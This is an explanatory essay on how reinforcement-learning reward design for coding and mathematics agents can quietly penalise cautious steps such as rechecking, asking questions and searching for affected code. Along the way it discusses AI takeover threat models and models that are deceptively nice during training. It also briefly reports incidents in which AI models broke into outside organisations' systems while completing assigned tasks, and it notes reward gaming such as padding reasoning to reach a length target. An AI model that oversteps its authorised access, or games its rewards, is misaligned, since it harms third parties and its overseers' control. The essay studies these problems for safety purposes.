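# Hidden costs of caution in coding and mathematics training environments

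## Caution and concern in environments without people

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing (pre-training), then adjust it until it answers questions, follows instructions and solves problems (post-training). Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and an update to the model makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. For coding and mathematics, a program can compute this reward, called a verifiable reward, by running tests on the code or comparing an answer with a known one. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use this method successfully and that the rest of the industry adopted it soon after.

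Training in coding and mathematics environments can run without people present. It can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, as Lambert notes, which would be hard to arrange with human judges. The absence of people may make a model less willing to ask, check, refuse or admit ignorance, depending on how developers build the tasks.

### One bug fix from start to finish

In an invented but typical case, someone reports that a function in an open-source calendar library crashes when it adds one year to 29 February. The model receives the text of the report and access to a container, an isolated computer system with the library's code inside. *SWE-World* (2026), a training system for coding agents, describes such a task by four items: the code repository, the exact version to start from, the problem statement, and a set of tests that a correct fix must pass. The model gets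 the first three but cannot see the tests.

The model then writes a command, perhaps one that lists the files. Software called the scaffold passes the command to the container and returns the output, which the model uses to write its next command. The model opens the file with the faulty function, reproduces the crash, edits four lines and runs the function again. The episode ends when the model issues the submit command, leaving a patch, which is the set of lines the model changed.

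The grader, the program that assigns the reward, then runs the hidden tests on the patched code. In *Agent-RLVR* (2025), another system of this type, regression tests check that existing features still work, and more focused tests check that the reported problem is fixed. The reward is 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses the same rule.

A mathematics problem is shorter. The model reads a request for, say, the sum of all primes below 20, reasons in writing, with or without a length limit, and puts its final answer in a marked box. The grader compares the contents of the box with the stored answer, 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

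A rollout is one complete attempt, from the problem statement to the reward. The environment consists of the task, the tools, the limits and the grader.

In *SWE-World*, the reward equals 1 if and only if all required tests pass under the patch, so it depends on nothing else in the rollout. Two rollouts that end in the same four changed lines earn the same reward, even if one model looked into every folder before touching it and the other deleted two folders without reading them. Some graders give partial credit in proportion to the number of tests passed, but they still score only the patch. Under such rules, careful conduct can affect the reward only by changing what is in the patch or by keeping the model from submitting one at all. Any other effect has to come from reward terms and limits that a designer adds.

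### What caution looks like with nobody there

Caution here means behaviour that uses steps or tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), or gives up progress, to avoid an error or a harm. Most forms of it could arise in the calendar bug example.

The model could ask a reasonable question, such as whether one year after 29 February 2024 is 28 February 2025 or 1 March 2025, if the bug report does not say. It could check its work, for instance by rerunning the library's whole test suite or trying a date in 1900, which was not a leap year. It could decline to run a command, such as one that clears disk space by deleting a directory whose contents it has not examined. On a mathematics problem, it could abstain, replying that it does not know or that the problem as stated has no answer. It could also stop and leave the work unfinished because continuing would require something nobody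 authorised.

Asking a question or stopping work is odd in a container, because both leave the decision to a person and no person is there. The reward formula in *SWE-Master* distinguishes several ways for a rollout to end: the model submits, it runs out of time, steps or tokens, or the container fails. It has no separate category for a model that halted because the request was ambiguous. *SWE-Master* leaves rollouts with a failed container out of the training update, so that a hardware fault does not count against the model. A rollout that ends in a good question is still included, and its reward is 0 because it has produced no patch that passes the tests.

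This isn't necessarily a problem, since the environment is meant to teach and most of these tasks have a right answer that the model could have found by trying. But the scoring is the same when the model asked a good question.

### Why anyone worries about this

This matters beyond software engineering because it bears on an older dispute over whether powerful AI systems will care about people at all.

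The hopeful case requires AI systems to care about people only slightly. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assumes that systems working against their developers' intentions have already seized power. Keeping humanity alive would then take probably well under a billionth of the resources those systems could eventually reach, so a slight preference for doing so would often be enough. The author, who calls the notes low-effort, guesses that the chance of at least some such motivation is perhaps 85 percent. That figure covers kindness, but also systems that spare people in order to trade with others who care about them, such as aliens. His argument for kindness is that people give some weight to what other existing creatures want, and a model may well pick up a similar preference without any serious effort to instil it. One reader who replied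 gave that route about a 1 percent chance, because an AI that cared about humans in the right way would hardly have taken over in the first place.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offer an account closer to present systems. On their account, a network learns in pre-training to simulate a huge cast of real and fictional characters, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, an assistant learned its good manners from people, just as it learned its grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah do not promise that this will last. They expect that much larger post-training would give a model more opportunity to acquire goals that belong to no character, though they noticed no weakening of their account during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

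Some writers doubt that training produces kindness at all. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humans became kind through particulars of their biology and ancestry, such as living in tribes where it was hard to deceive others. Training a network shares few of those particulars. The network may solve the problems that kindness solved for our ancestors in some other way, as a submarine moves through water without swimming, and any kindness that did appear might not survive the system's later changes to itself. Yudkowsky and Soares also put little trust in imitation. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* argues that a network that can reproduce a human trait does not necessarily have it.

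Others grant that today's models have something like kindness but expect reinforcement learning to remove it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the fullest argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He reasons that an AI can find the actions needed to accomplish impressive things in only two ways that work in practice. It can imitate skilled humans and inherit their ordinary restraint, or it can search for whatever actions bring about a desired result, in which case it has no restraint unless someone builds it in. He thinks nobody yet knows how to do that. In his view, present language models are mostly decent because they get nearly all of their ability from imitation. In a comment on a 2026 blog post, *we need to rl less*, he adds that more reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards should dilute the decency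 further, though he says it is unclear how fast. A reader of his essay objected that a model that starts from human imitation might become better at pursuing results and still pursue human-like ones.

The blog post argues that developers train models on programming tasks at the very edge of their ability, which leaves the models no slack for considerations that the grader does not reward. Its main evidence is a set of incidents from the summer of 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations while working on assigned tasks. The models certainly put completing the task ahead of restraint, but the incidents cannot show which part of training was responsible.

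### The reassurance, and the trouble with it

Training on coding and mathematics might seem unlikely to make a model less kind, because these environments contain no people to treat well or badly. A model that cares a little about people and one that doesn't care at all would write the same leap-year fix and receive the same reward of 1, so training would not favor either one. On this view, a developer could train a model on bug reports indefinitely without making it less kind.

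The reasoning is sound but limited, and the optimistic case depends on a similar argument. A preference to which a system would devote only a billionth of its resources can persist if nothing selects against it, but this reason for optimism no longer holds if the preference lowers reward in rollout after rollout.

The reassurance is weak because care for people often affects behavior even when nobody else is around. An engineer looks inside a folder before deleting it because it may hold someone's work, and asks which date a function should return because someone will have to live with the answer. Habits like these can also appear in a container, where they use up steps. The important question is whether they also lower the reward, and the reassurance doesn't address it.

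Byrnes would say that even this concedes too much, because he thinks the amount of reward-driven learning does the damage, whether or not any particular habit reduces reward. Experiments can provide evidence on this claim. For example, in *Helpfulness Hurts*, Brazilek and Seawell (2026) gave a small model compassion towards animals and then compared how coding and helpfulness training affected it.

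### Conflicting, neutral, aligned

A behaviour is reward-conflicting in a given environment if it lowers expected reward, the average reward a model would receive over many attempts. It is reward-neutral (some writers say reward-orthogonal) if it leaves expected reward unchanged, and reward-aligned if it raises expected reward.

Whether a cautious behavior is reward-aligned, reward-neutral or reward-conflicting depends on the environment. Consider one more run of the test suite before submitting, with invented numbers. Suppose the model's first fix passes the hidden tests in 70 attempts out of 100, for an expected reward of 0.70. If the extra run exposes mistakes that the model can repair, turning five of the failures into passes, expected reward rises to 0.75 and checking is reward-aligned. On simpler tasks where the extra run never finds anything, expected reward stays at 0.70 and checking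 is reward-neutral. If a designer then deducts 0.02 for the additional text, expected reward on the simpler tasks falls to 0.68 and checking becomes reward-conflicting. On the harder tasks, checking is still reward-aligned because expected reward is 0.73, compared with 0.70 without the extra run.

The model did the same thing every time. To call checking, or asking, or abstaining reward-conflicting without naming the task, the limits and the grader is therefore to say nothing definite. (How hard a gap of 0.02 pushes on a model is a further matter, which depends on how the update compares one attempt with another.)

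### What a loss of caution does not prove

Anyone with the logs can observe a model's caution by counting the questions it asked, the tests it reran and the commands it declined to run. Concern is the disposition behind caution to give weight to how an action affects others. Logs don't contain concern, so people infer it from a model's conduct, as they do with each other.

The inference is unreliable in both directions. A model may rerun its tests because doing so raises its score, without giving any weight to anyone's interests. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives a general reason to expect such cases. Training rewards actions, and many different motives can lead to the same successful action, so training determines motives much less firmly than actions. A nice model and a deceptively nice one would behave identically throughout training. The essay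 also considers the objection that "motives" may be only a human interpretation of patterns of action. It responds that something beyond visible behaviour does seem to shape how models act in new situations, though it describes its evidence as suggestive. Here, "concern" need only mean whatever in a model produces caution across many settings when other people's interests are at stake.

A model can also be concerned for others without being cautious. If it has learned that the container disappears after every rollout, deleting a folder unread hurts nobody and isn't callous. A model that stops checking during training may therefore have learned only that its containers are temporary. It may instead have picked up a habit confined to coding tasks, or come to give less weight to other people's interests everywhere. The account in Marks and colleagues gives some reason to take the last possibility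 seriously. On that account, a training update strengthens whichever characters would have acted as the model did, and people who delete things unread tend to be careless. The context also matters on this account, because an act that the instructions plainly permit is little evidence of the character of whoever performs it.

A model that becomes less cautious during training has not necessarily become less concerned about people. A drop in the number of questions or checks in the training logs is equally consistent with a loss of caution alone and with a loss of concern as well. Telling the two apart requires observing the model in other settings, where a deletion could destroy somebody's work.

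## How a small cost becomes a training signal

### Adding up one careful step

One more run of the test suite before submitting can change the patch, incur a deduction for the extra text, and bring the rollout closer to a limit on time, turns or tokens. Its effect on expected reward is the sum of these:

$$\text{net effect} = \Delta p - c - hL$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the change in the probability of passing, among rollouts that finish inside the limits, $c$ is the explicit penalty, $h$ is the added chance of hitting a limit, and $L$ is the reward a rollout loses by hitting it. The same calculation applies to asking a question, looking inside a folder or refusing to run a command.

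On the harder tasks in the earlier example, $\Delta p$ was 0.05 and $c$ was 0.02, for a net gain of 0.03. Suppose the test suite is slow, and the extra run pushes 4 in 100 rollouts past the time limit. Those rollouts earn nothing for the patch, instead of an average of 0.75. The expected loss is 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03, which cancels the gain and makes checking reward-neutral. If the suite were even slower, checking would be reward-conflicting even though it caught as many bugs as before.

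Benefits that the grader can't detect add nothing to the reward. If the tests don't depend on a folder, checking its contents before deleting it has a $\Delta p$ of 0, even if the check would save someone's thesis. The net effect of checking on the reward therefore can't be positive, and any deduction makes it negative.

### From rewards to advantages

A net effect of −0.02 sounds negligible beside a reward of 1 for passing. How much it matters depends on the rule that turns rewards into updates. A widely used rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. The model attempts the same task several times, and each rollout $i$ in the group receives an advantage:

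$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The rollout's reward is $r_i$. Subtracting the group's mean compares this reward with those of the model's other attempts at the same task, so a reward of 1 earns no credit when every attempt gets 1. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* avoided training that second model by averaging the rewards of 64 attempts per question. The standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean) measures how widely the rewards spread, and dividing by it puts every group on the same scale.

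The update makes every token of a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In one training run that Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-MILE*, a system for coding agents, 9,600 rollouts contained about 455,000 turns, or about 47 each, and every turn in a rollout shared the same test-based advantage. A check may be only one of those turns, but the update can still change how likely it is. The check occurs only in careful rollouts, while the update's effects on whatever careful and plain rollouts have in common largely cancel.

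Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences. If every difference within a group becomes fifty times smaller, so does the standard deviation, and the advantages stay the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts, the advantages depend only on which one scored higher.

Scaling up the reward differences within a group does little harm when rewards are pass-or-fail. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, calculates that with eight rollouts the scaling varies by a factor of only about 1.5 between groups that contain both passes and failures. A deduction for extra text produces fractional rewards, which can differ by almost nothing within a group and still have their differences scaled up to full size. One of the paper's training runs with fractional rewards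 broke down, though another with a different set-up did not, and the paper treats the extreme amplification as a worst case.

### When every attempt passes

Suppose eight rollouts on the leap-year bug all pass. Four of them first reran the whole test suite and lost 0.02 for the extra text, so they score 0.98 and the other four score 1.00. The mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the careful rollouts get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1.

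A group with four passes at 1 and four failures at 0 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its advantages are also −1 and +1. GRPO therefore discourages the extra test run in the first group as strongly as it discourages a broken patch in the second. A deduction of 0.002 would give the same advantages. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) mentions a constant that stabilises the standard deviation, and the effect fades only when the deduction is about as small as that constant.

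If only one of the eight is careful, its advantage is −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. So as checking becomes rarer, each remaining instance is penalized more, although the group's total update gets smaller.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) derives the general formula for a weighted penalty added to the task reward. When every rollout passes, the weight cancels out. The paper's experiments fit this. They tested an existing method that takes at most about 0.01 from the reward of a correct answer, depending on its length relative to the rest of the group. After 800 training steps, accuracy on MATH500, a set of mostly manageable problems, was 76.0 percent, compared with 87.2 percent under plain GRPO, and answers had shrunk from 5,788 tokens to 1,349. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, accuracy hardly changed. Making the penalty twenty times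 larger shortened the MATH500 answers only slightly more, to 1,265 tokens, but lowered accuracy to 60.5 percent. These results concern reasoning in general, and checking is only part of what a shorter answer leaves out.

The example with eight passes is simpler than real training, where rollouts differ in length for many reasons. Suppose half the careful rollouts and half the plain ones lose another 0.10 for wordy reasoning. The standard deviation rises to 0.051, and the average advantage becomes about −0.2 for careful rollouts and +0.2 for plain ones. This effect is a fifth of its earlier size, but still twenty times the 0.01 difference between each kind's average reward and the overall mean.

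### When some attempts fail

In a second group, four rollouts pass and four fail, and two of the passes are careful ones that score 0.98. The mean and standard deviation are both about 0.495, so plain passes get an advantage of about 1.02, careful passes about 0.98, and failures about −1.00. The update reinforces both kinds of pass, and the gap between their advantages is 0.04, compared with 2 in the all-pass group.

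If none of the failed rollouts included a check, training on this group favors checking, because the six rollouts without a check average −0.33. This is how training over many groups reinforces a check that actually prevents failures.

The deduction therefore weighs most on tasks the model already solves. At a pass rate of 50 percent, a group of eight almost never passes entirely; at 90 percent, 43 percent of groups do, and at 99 percent, 92 percent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the same arithmetic to 215,608 mathematics problems with known pass rates for one 8-billion-parameter model. With eight attempts per problem, 44 percent of groups would be unanimous, either all right or all wrong. The all-right share grows as a model improves, and *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, logged such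 a rise during its own run. (Groups that fail entirely also discourage caution if the designer charges failed rollouts for their text. If only passes pay, those groups produce no update.)

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, worry that a fixed penalty per token can outweigh the reward for a correct answer when a hard problem needs very long reasoning. They would rather penalize length on easy problems, where they consider the extra text redundant. They are right about large penalties, but a deduction of 0.02 is far smaller. The extra text is also redundant only in the sense that it doesn't improve the grade, and looking inside a folder before deleting it is always redundant in that sense.

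### A useful check can still lose ground

Dividing by the standard deviation can make training discourage a check that raises expected reward. Suppose a check raises the pass rate on an easy task from 0.95 to 0.99 but reduces the reward by 0.02 whenever the patch passes. Expected reward still rises from 0.95 to about 0.97.

When half the rollouts in each group of eight are careful, every rollout passes in about 78 percent of groups, and the careful rollouts in those groups come out 2 behind the plain ones. In the remaining groups at least one rollout fails, usually a plain one, and the careful rollouts come out about 0.5 ahead on average. Across all groups, the careful rollouts are roughly 1.5 behind, so training makes the model check less even though checking earns more reward. With the variation in wordiness from the earlier example, they are still behind, but only by about 0.2.

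This happens because the division changes what training maximises. For pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick show that updates without the division raise the average pass rate, while dividing gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. Their analysis does not cover fractional rewards, where the distortion can be far larger. A positive net effect in the accounting formula therefore does not guarantee that GRPO will reinforce the behaviour.

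### What weakens the signal

The advantages change when a designer removes the deduction, removes the division, or discards groups that agree.

| Training rule | All eight pass: careful / plain | Four pass, four fail: careful pass / plain pass |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a 0.02 deduction | −1 / +1 | +0.98 / +1.02 |
| GRPO with no deduction | 0 / 0 | +1 / +1 |
| No division by the standard deviation | −0.01 / +0.01 | +0.485 / +0.505 |
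| Groups that all pass or all fail discarded | no update | +0.98 / +1.02 |

Without a deduction, all eight passes score 1 and the group gives no signal. Checking therefore doesn't lower the score on a task the model has mastered, as long as it stays within the limits.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed dropping the division and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". They objected that the division gives too much weight to questions on which almost all attempts succeed or almost all fail. In the all-pass group, Dr. GRPO still pushes against checking, but the gap of 0.02 is now one fiftieth of the gap between a pass and a failure. For the check that lifts the pass rate from 0.95 to 0.99, the average gap is 0.02 in favour of checking, as the accounting formula predicts. Cui and colleagues also leave out the division in their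 coding-agent system, where they compare each rollout with the average of the others.

Small advantages can regain some influence late in training. If nearly every group passes, the deductions may supply most of the remaining gradient. Common optimisers such as AdamW scale each step to the recent size of the gradients, so the steps won't shrink in proportion as the gradients get smaller.

Dropping the division can also reduce learning on hard problems. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the hardest quarter of problems reached a pass rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. The choice does not always make a clear difference to accuracy, however. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems for 80 steps and found that Dr. GRPO beat the standard method by 0.003 in one run and 0.018 in another, about the size of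 the difference between runs. According to the paper, accuracy was 18 percent and every variant was still improving. At that level, a group of eight answers would almost never all pass, so the experiment provides little evidence about groups that do, where small deductions matter most.

Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by the length of each rollout. With that division, a careful pass that is twice as long as a plain one gets half the reinforcement per token, even when the rewards are identical. Liu and colleagues argue that this favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the incorrect ones. The accounting formula leaves out this effect because it counts only reward. The consequences for checking are hard to predict, since a long failed rollout is also penalised less per token. In their experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers under GRPO kept getting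 longer after the reward had begun to level off, and Dr. GRPO largely stopped this growth.

*DAPO* keeps the division by the standard deviation but adds dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose answers are all correct or all incorrect and samples new groups until the batch is full. This filter uses only the number of correct answers, not the total reward, which in *DAPO* also includes a penalty for overlong answers. It discards the group with four rewards of 0.98 and four of 1.00 because all eight answers are correct. A filter that discarded only groups with identical total rewards would keep that group, along with its advantages of −1 and +1.

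This filter reverses the result for the check that raises the pass rate from 0.95 to 0.99. Only groups with a failure remain, and in those groups careful rollouts come out about 0.5 ahead. That lead may still understate the value of preventing a failure. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that failures on easy tasks tend to be penalized too lightly once unanimous groups are dropped. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua introduced the filter for efficiency, since groups whose rollouts all get the same result waste computation. Adding it as the last of their changes raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50.

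### Measuring the cost in a real environment

A developer can estimate how much reward a cautious behaviour loses from logged rollouts. The simplest way is to sample many rollouts on one task, label those that contain the behaviour, and subtract the average reward of the rollouts without it from the average reward of those with it. The developer can then use separate records of passes, deductions and limit hits to identify which term of the reward formula causes the difference.

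Liu and colleagues made the pass-rate part of this comparison for self-reflection, in which a model rechecks or reconsiders its reasoning. They chose mathematics questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared accuracy with and without reflection. In nearly half the cases, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. The researchers identified reflection by combining a keyword search with a second model's judgement, because the words "check again" can occur in a response that merely tries one number after another.

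Rollouts with and without checking need to be compared within each task because models are more cautious on harder tasks. For example, checking might raise the pass rate from 95 to 97 percent on an easy task and from 30 to 40 percent on a hard one. If the model checks in 20 of 100 rollouts on the easy task and 80 of 100 on the hard one, the pooled pass rate is 51 percent with checking and 82 percent without it. Checking then looks harmful in the pooled results even though it helps on both tasks. Liu and colleagues suspect that a similar effect explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's incorrect answers averaged 8,206 characters and its correct ones 4,965.

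Even within one task, careful and plain rollouts may differ before the check begins. A model may rerun the tests because the patch it has just written looks doubtful. If so, the careful rollouts started from worse patches, and comparing them with the plain ones makes checking look less useful than it is.

Running the check at random avoids the problem. When the model is about to submit, the scaffold flips a coin to decide whether to run the whole test suite and show the model the output, or to let the submission through. The coin flip doesn't depend on the quality of the patch, so the difference in average reward between the two groups estimates the effect of the check. Copying the container at that moment and continuing both ways from the same patch makes the estimate more precise.

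The pass-rate term is harder to measure than the deduction. On tasks with a pass rate near 70 percent, distinguishing a change of 0.02 from chance takes around 8,000 rollouts in each group by the usual statistical standards, unless copied containers reduce the noise. A developer can calculate the deduction from the added tokens without running an experiment.

A forced check also measures the average effect over all patches, including many that the model would have submitted without rechecking. Measuring the effect of the model's own checks would require randomly blocking some of its attempts to rerun the tests.

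## Length penalties and extra checking

The 0.02 deduction for extra text in the calendar examples was invented, but developers do penalize length for practical reasons. The formula they choose determines which careful rollouts lose reward and how much they lose.

### Why developers charge for length

Reasoning models write many tokens that seem to achieve nothing, and every token takes computing time. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys attempts to shorten this text. It describes models that reason at length even about trivial questions, which wastes computation and keeps users waiting. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two friends want to raise $200 and have earned $83 and $91. The original model calculates the missing $26 in its reasoning and again in its answer, using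 265 tokens in total. A model trained with a length penalty calculates it only once and uses 54 tokens.

In *SWE-TRACE*, which describes a training system from the phone maker vivo, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) report that coding agents may also repeat themselves, even in successful rollouts. They reread files, discard their own edits and rerun tests with little benefit. In a coding environment, executing a command typically costs more than generating it. Developers pay for many thousands of rollouts, and later for every customer's request, so they have good reason to want shorter rollouts and responses.

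### What the charge looks like

The plainest version charges correct answers a fixed price per token. Peng and colleagues write it as

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma \ell & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\ell$ is the length in tokens and $\gamma$ is the price. A careful correct answer always loses to a quick correct one, by $\gamma$ times the difference in length. It still beats a wrong answer comfortably if $\gamma\ell$ stays well below 1. Wrong answers earn 0 at any length, so a check in a failed rollout is free. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) considers a stricter variant that subtracts the same price from every answer, right or wrong.

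A second approach compares each correct answer with the other correct answers to the same problem. In the version that Peng and colleagues propose, the charge is

$$\frac{\beta}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{\ell - \text{mean length}}{\text{standard deviation of length}}$$

with both statistics taken over the correct answers only, and $\beta$ setting the overall weight. The careful answer loses here as well. As in GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation discards absolute size, so if half the correct answers contain a check and nothing else differs, a check of 10 tokens costs exactly as much as a check of 1,000. The comparison also never runs out. As the model's answers get shorter the average falls with them, and there is always a longer half to charge.

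Developers can also put a target length in the prompt. Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, work with L1, a model that Aggarwal and Welleck had trained to follow a length request, and they add the words "Think for n tokens" to each question. A simple reward for this purpose subtracts an amount proportional to the distance from the target:

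$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|\ell - \ell_{\text{target}}|$$

When a model is rewarded for approaching a target length, a careful answer scores higher than a quick one if the target leaves room for a check, because the quick answer is penalized for being too short. However, the model can also reach the target without checking its work. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model rewarded this way can pad its reasoning with repetition.

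Some developers make a certain amount of text free. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, discloses this reward for a successful rollout of $n$ tokens:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & n \le N \\ 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N) & n > N \end{cases}$$

A careful pass and a quick pass score the same if both stay within the allowance of $N$ tokens. A careful pass that exceeds the allowance scores lower, though each additional token lowers the score by less than the one before. The count includes the model's reasoning, messages and commands, but not the commands' output. If a model searches for every file that mentions a certain function, the search command and the model's reasoning about the results count, but the list of files does not.

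*HMPO* (2026) describes a much harsher rule, in which a correct answer earns 0, the same as a wrong one, if it exceeds a length budget that adapts during training. The rule was intended to clearly rank correctness above brevity, but it doesn't reward correctness in answers that exceed the budget.

The table applies all five rules to a quick correct answer of 3,000 tokens and a careful correct answer that adds 1,000 tokens of checking. The penalty amounts are invented. For the relative penalty, half of the correct answers are quick and half are careful.

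| Rule | Quick, 3,000 tokens | Careful, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 per token | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Relative to other correct answers, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 0.00002 per token of distance from a target of 4,000 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Logarithmic above 3,500 free tokens, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Nothing for answers above 3,500 tokens | above 0 | 0 |

*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* describes a rule that combines several of these ideas in a system that predicts what a shopper will search for next. The final reward is the quality of the prediction multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the reasoning exceeds a budget. The rule sets this budget from the shorter of the model's own good attempts at the same input. Reasoning that stays below the budget gets no bonus, but a careful attempt that exceeds it still gets a lower reward than a quick attempt of the same quality.

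### Checks that can pay and checks that can't

Under the plain linear charge, a check of $\Delta\ell$ tokens raises expected reward if

$$\Delta p > \frac{p\,\gamma\,\Delta\ell}{1-\gamma(\ell+\Delta\ell)}$$

where $p$ is the pass rate without the check and $\Delta p$ is the improvement. The numerator is what the check costs in the rollouts that would have passed anyway. The denominator is what a rescued rollout is worth after paying for its own text.

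With a pass rate of 0.70 for the calendar fix and the length penalties in the first row of the table, rerunning the tests takes 1,000 tokens and the break-even $\Delta p$ is 0.015. Expected reward therefore stays about the same if the rerun turns 15 failures per 1,000 rollouts into passes. If it turns 50 into passes, expected reward rises from 0.70 × 0.94 = 0.658 to 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.690, and training would tend to reinforce the rerun.

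Now suppose that before changing a small helper function, the model searches the repository for other code that uses it. It finds a payroll script that no test covers. The search also takes 1,000 tokens. As with looking inside a folder that no test uses, $\Delta p$ is 0, and expected reward falls to 0.70 × 0.92 = 0.644. If the model acts on what it finds, perhaps by keeping the old behaviour available for the script, it writes even more text and passes no more tests.

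If the regression tests did run the payroll script, the same search would prevent some failures and could gain enough reward to offset the length penalty. From here on, "protective" describes a check that guards something the tests don't reach. Adding a test that covers it can turn a protective check into one that increases net reward.

### Neutral until somebody sets a price

Without a length penalty, the payroll search does not lower the reward, because a pass-or-fail reward scores all passing rollouts the same. Han and colleagues consider this a defect, since nothing stops a model from drifting towards ever longer rollouts.

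They're right about the drift, but when the reward ignores length, protective checks also neither gain nor lose reward. The reward doesn't distinguish the payroll search from an aimless reread, so a designer who wants to discourage rereading will usually penalize both.

To address this, *SWE-TRACE* uses a second model to score each finished rollout against a rubric written for the task. The rubric may cover whether the agent changed the right files, preserved some property of the code, avoided repeated and ineffective validation, and stayed within a reasonable number of steps. The final reward keeps every pass above every failure. With a setting of 0.75, chosen here for illustration, passes score between 0.75 and 1 and failures between 0 and 0.25, and the rubric determines where in that range each rollout falls. A careful pass can therefore score below a quick pass, though it could also score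 above it if the rubric happened to include the property that the care protected.

Han and colleagues also penalize repeated checking in the example rollouts that the model imitates before reinforcement learning begins. They build these rollouts by choosing, at each step, the candidate action with the best score. The score rises with progress on the tests and useful debugging information, and it falls with tokens, repeated file reads, and repeated test runs without meaningful edits in between. They then remove actions from each successful example that could be cut without affecting the final result, including repeated inspection of the repository after the model has found the code that the tests concern.

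Most of what this procedure cuts is probably clutter. A programmer learns nothing new from running the same tests twice on unchanged code, unless the tests are unreliable. But when a search for other code that uses a function leads to no change in the patch, it looks much like the repeated inspection that the procedure cuts. A model trained on such examples may have lost most of the habit of making these searches before reinforcement learning begins.

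A developer can limit length without penalizing each token. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), the model solves several mathematics problems together within a shared budget, for instance three problems in 5,120 tokens. Tokens within the budget carry no penalty, so extra reasoning hurts only when it crowds out another answer. According to *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, a check that raises the chance of solving one of $N$ problems by $\Delta p$ adds $\Delta p/N$ to the reward if it displaces nothing. A check with no effect on the answers would be neutral until space ran short, when it would cause the same problem as under any hard limit.

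### How much lies outside the tests

Protective checks would matter little if tests caught nearly everything people care about. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published evidence on whether tests do this. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks drawn from real problems in open-source projects. An automated grader runs tests on each patch, much as the graders in training environments do.

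METR recruited four active maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They said whether they would accept it or ask for changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. For the main analysis, METR sent them only the patches that had passed the automated grader and counted the others as rejected.

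Maintainers disagree, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of these. METR then divided the acceptance rate of each model's patches by 68 percent, so a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100 percent.

Even after this correction, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's (standard error 2.7). Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

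Not all of the rejected half were reckless patches. METR sorted the reasons for rejection into poor code quality, such as verbose code that ignores the project's conventions, failures of core functionality, and breaking other code in the project. Complaints about style have little to do with caution. The patches that broke other code are closest to the payroll script, because they passed the tests and a model that had looked for the breakage would have earned no more reward than one that hadn't. Failures of core functionality matter too, since a model that tested its fix more thoroughly than the grader did would have gained nothing for it.

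METR also cautions against reading the result as a limit on ability. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and better prompting might have solved many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. For training environments, the important finding is the size of the gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgement. Greater ability does not close that gap by itself, since a more able model may just pass more tests.

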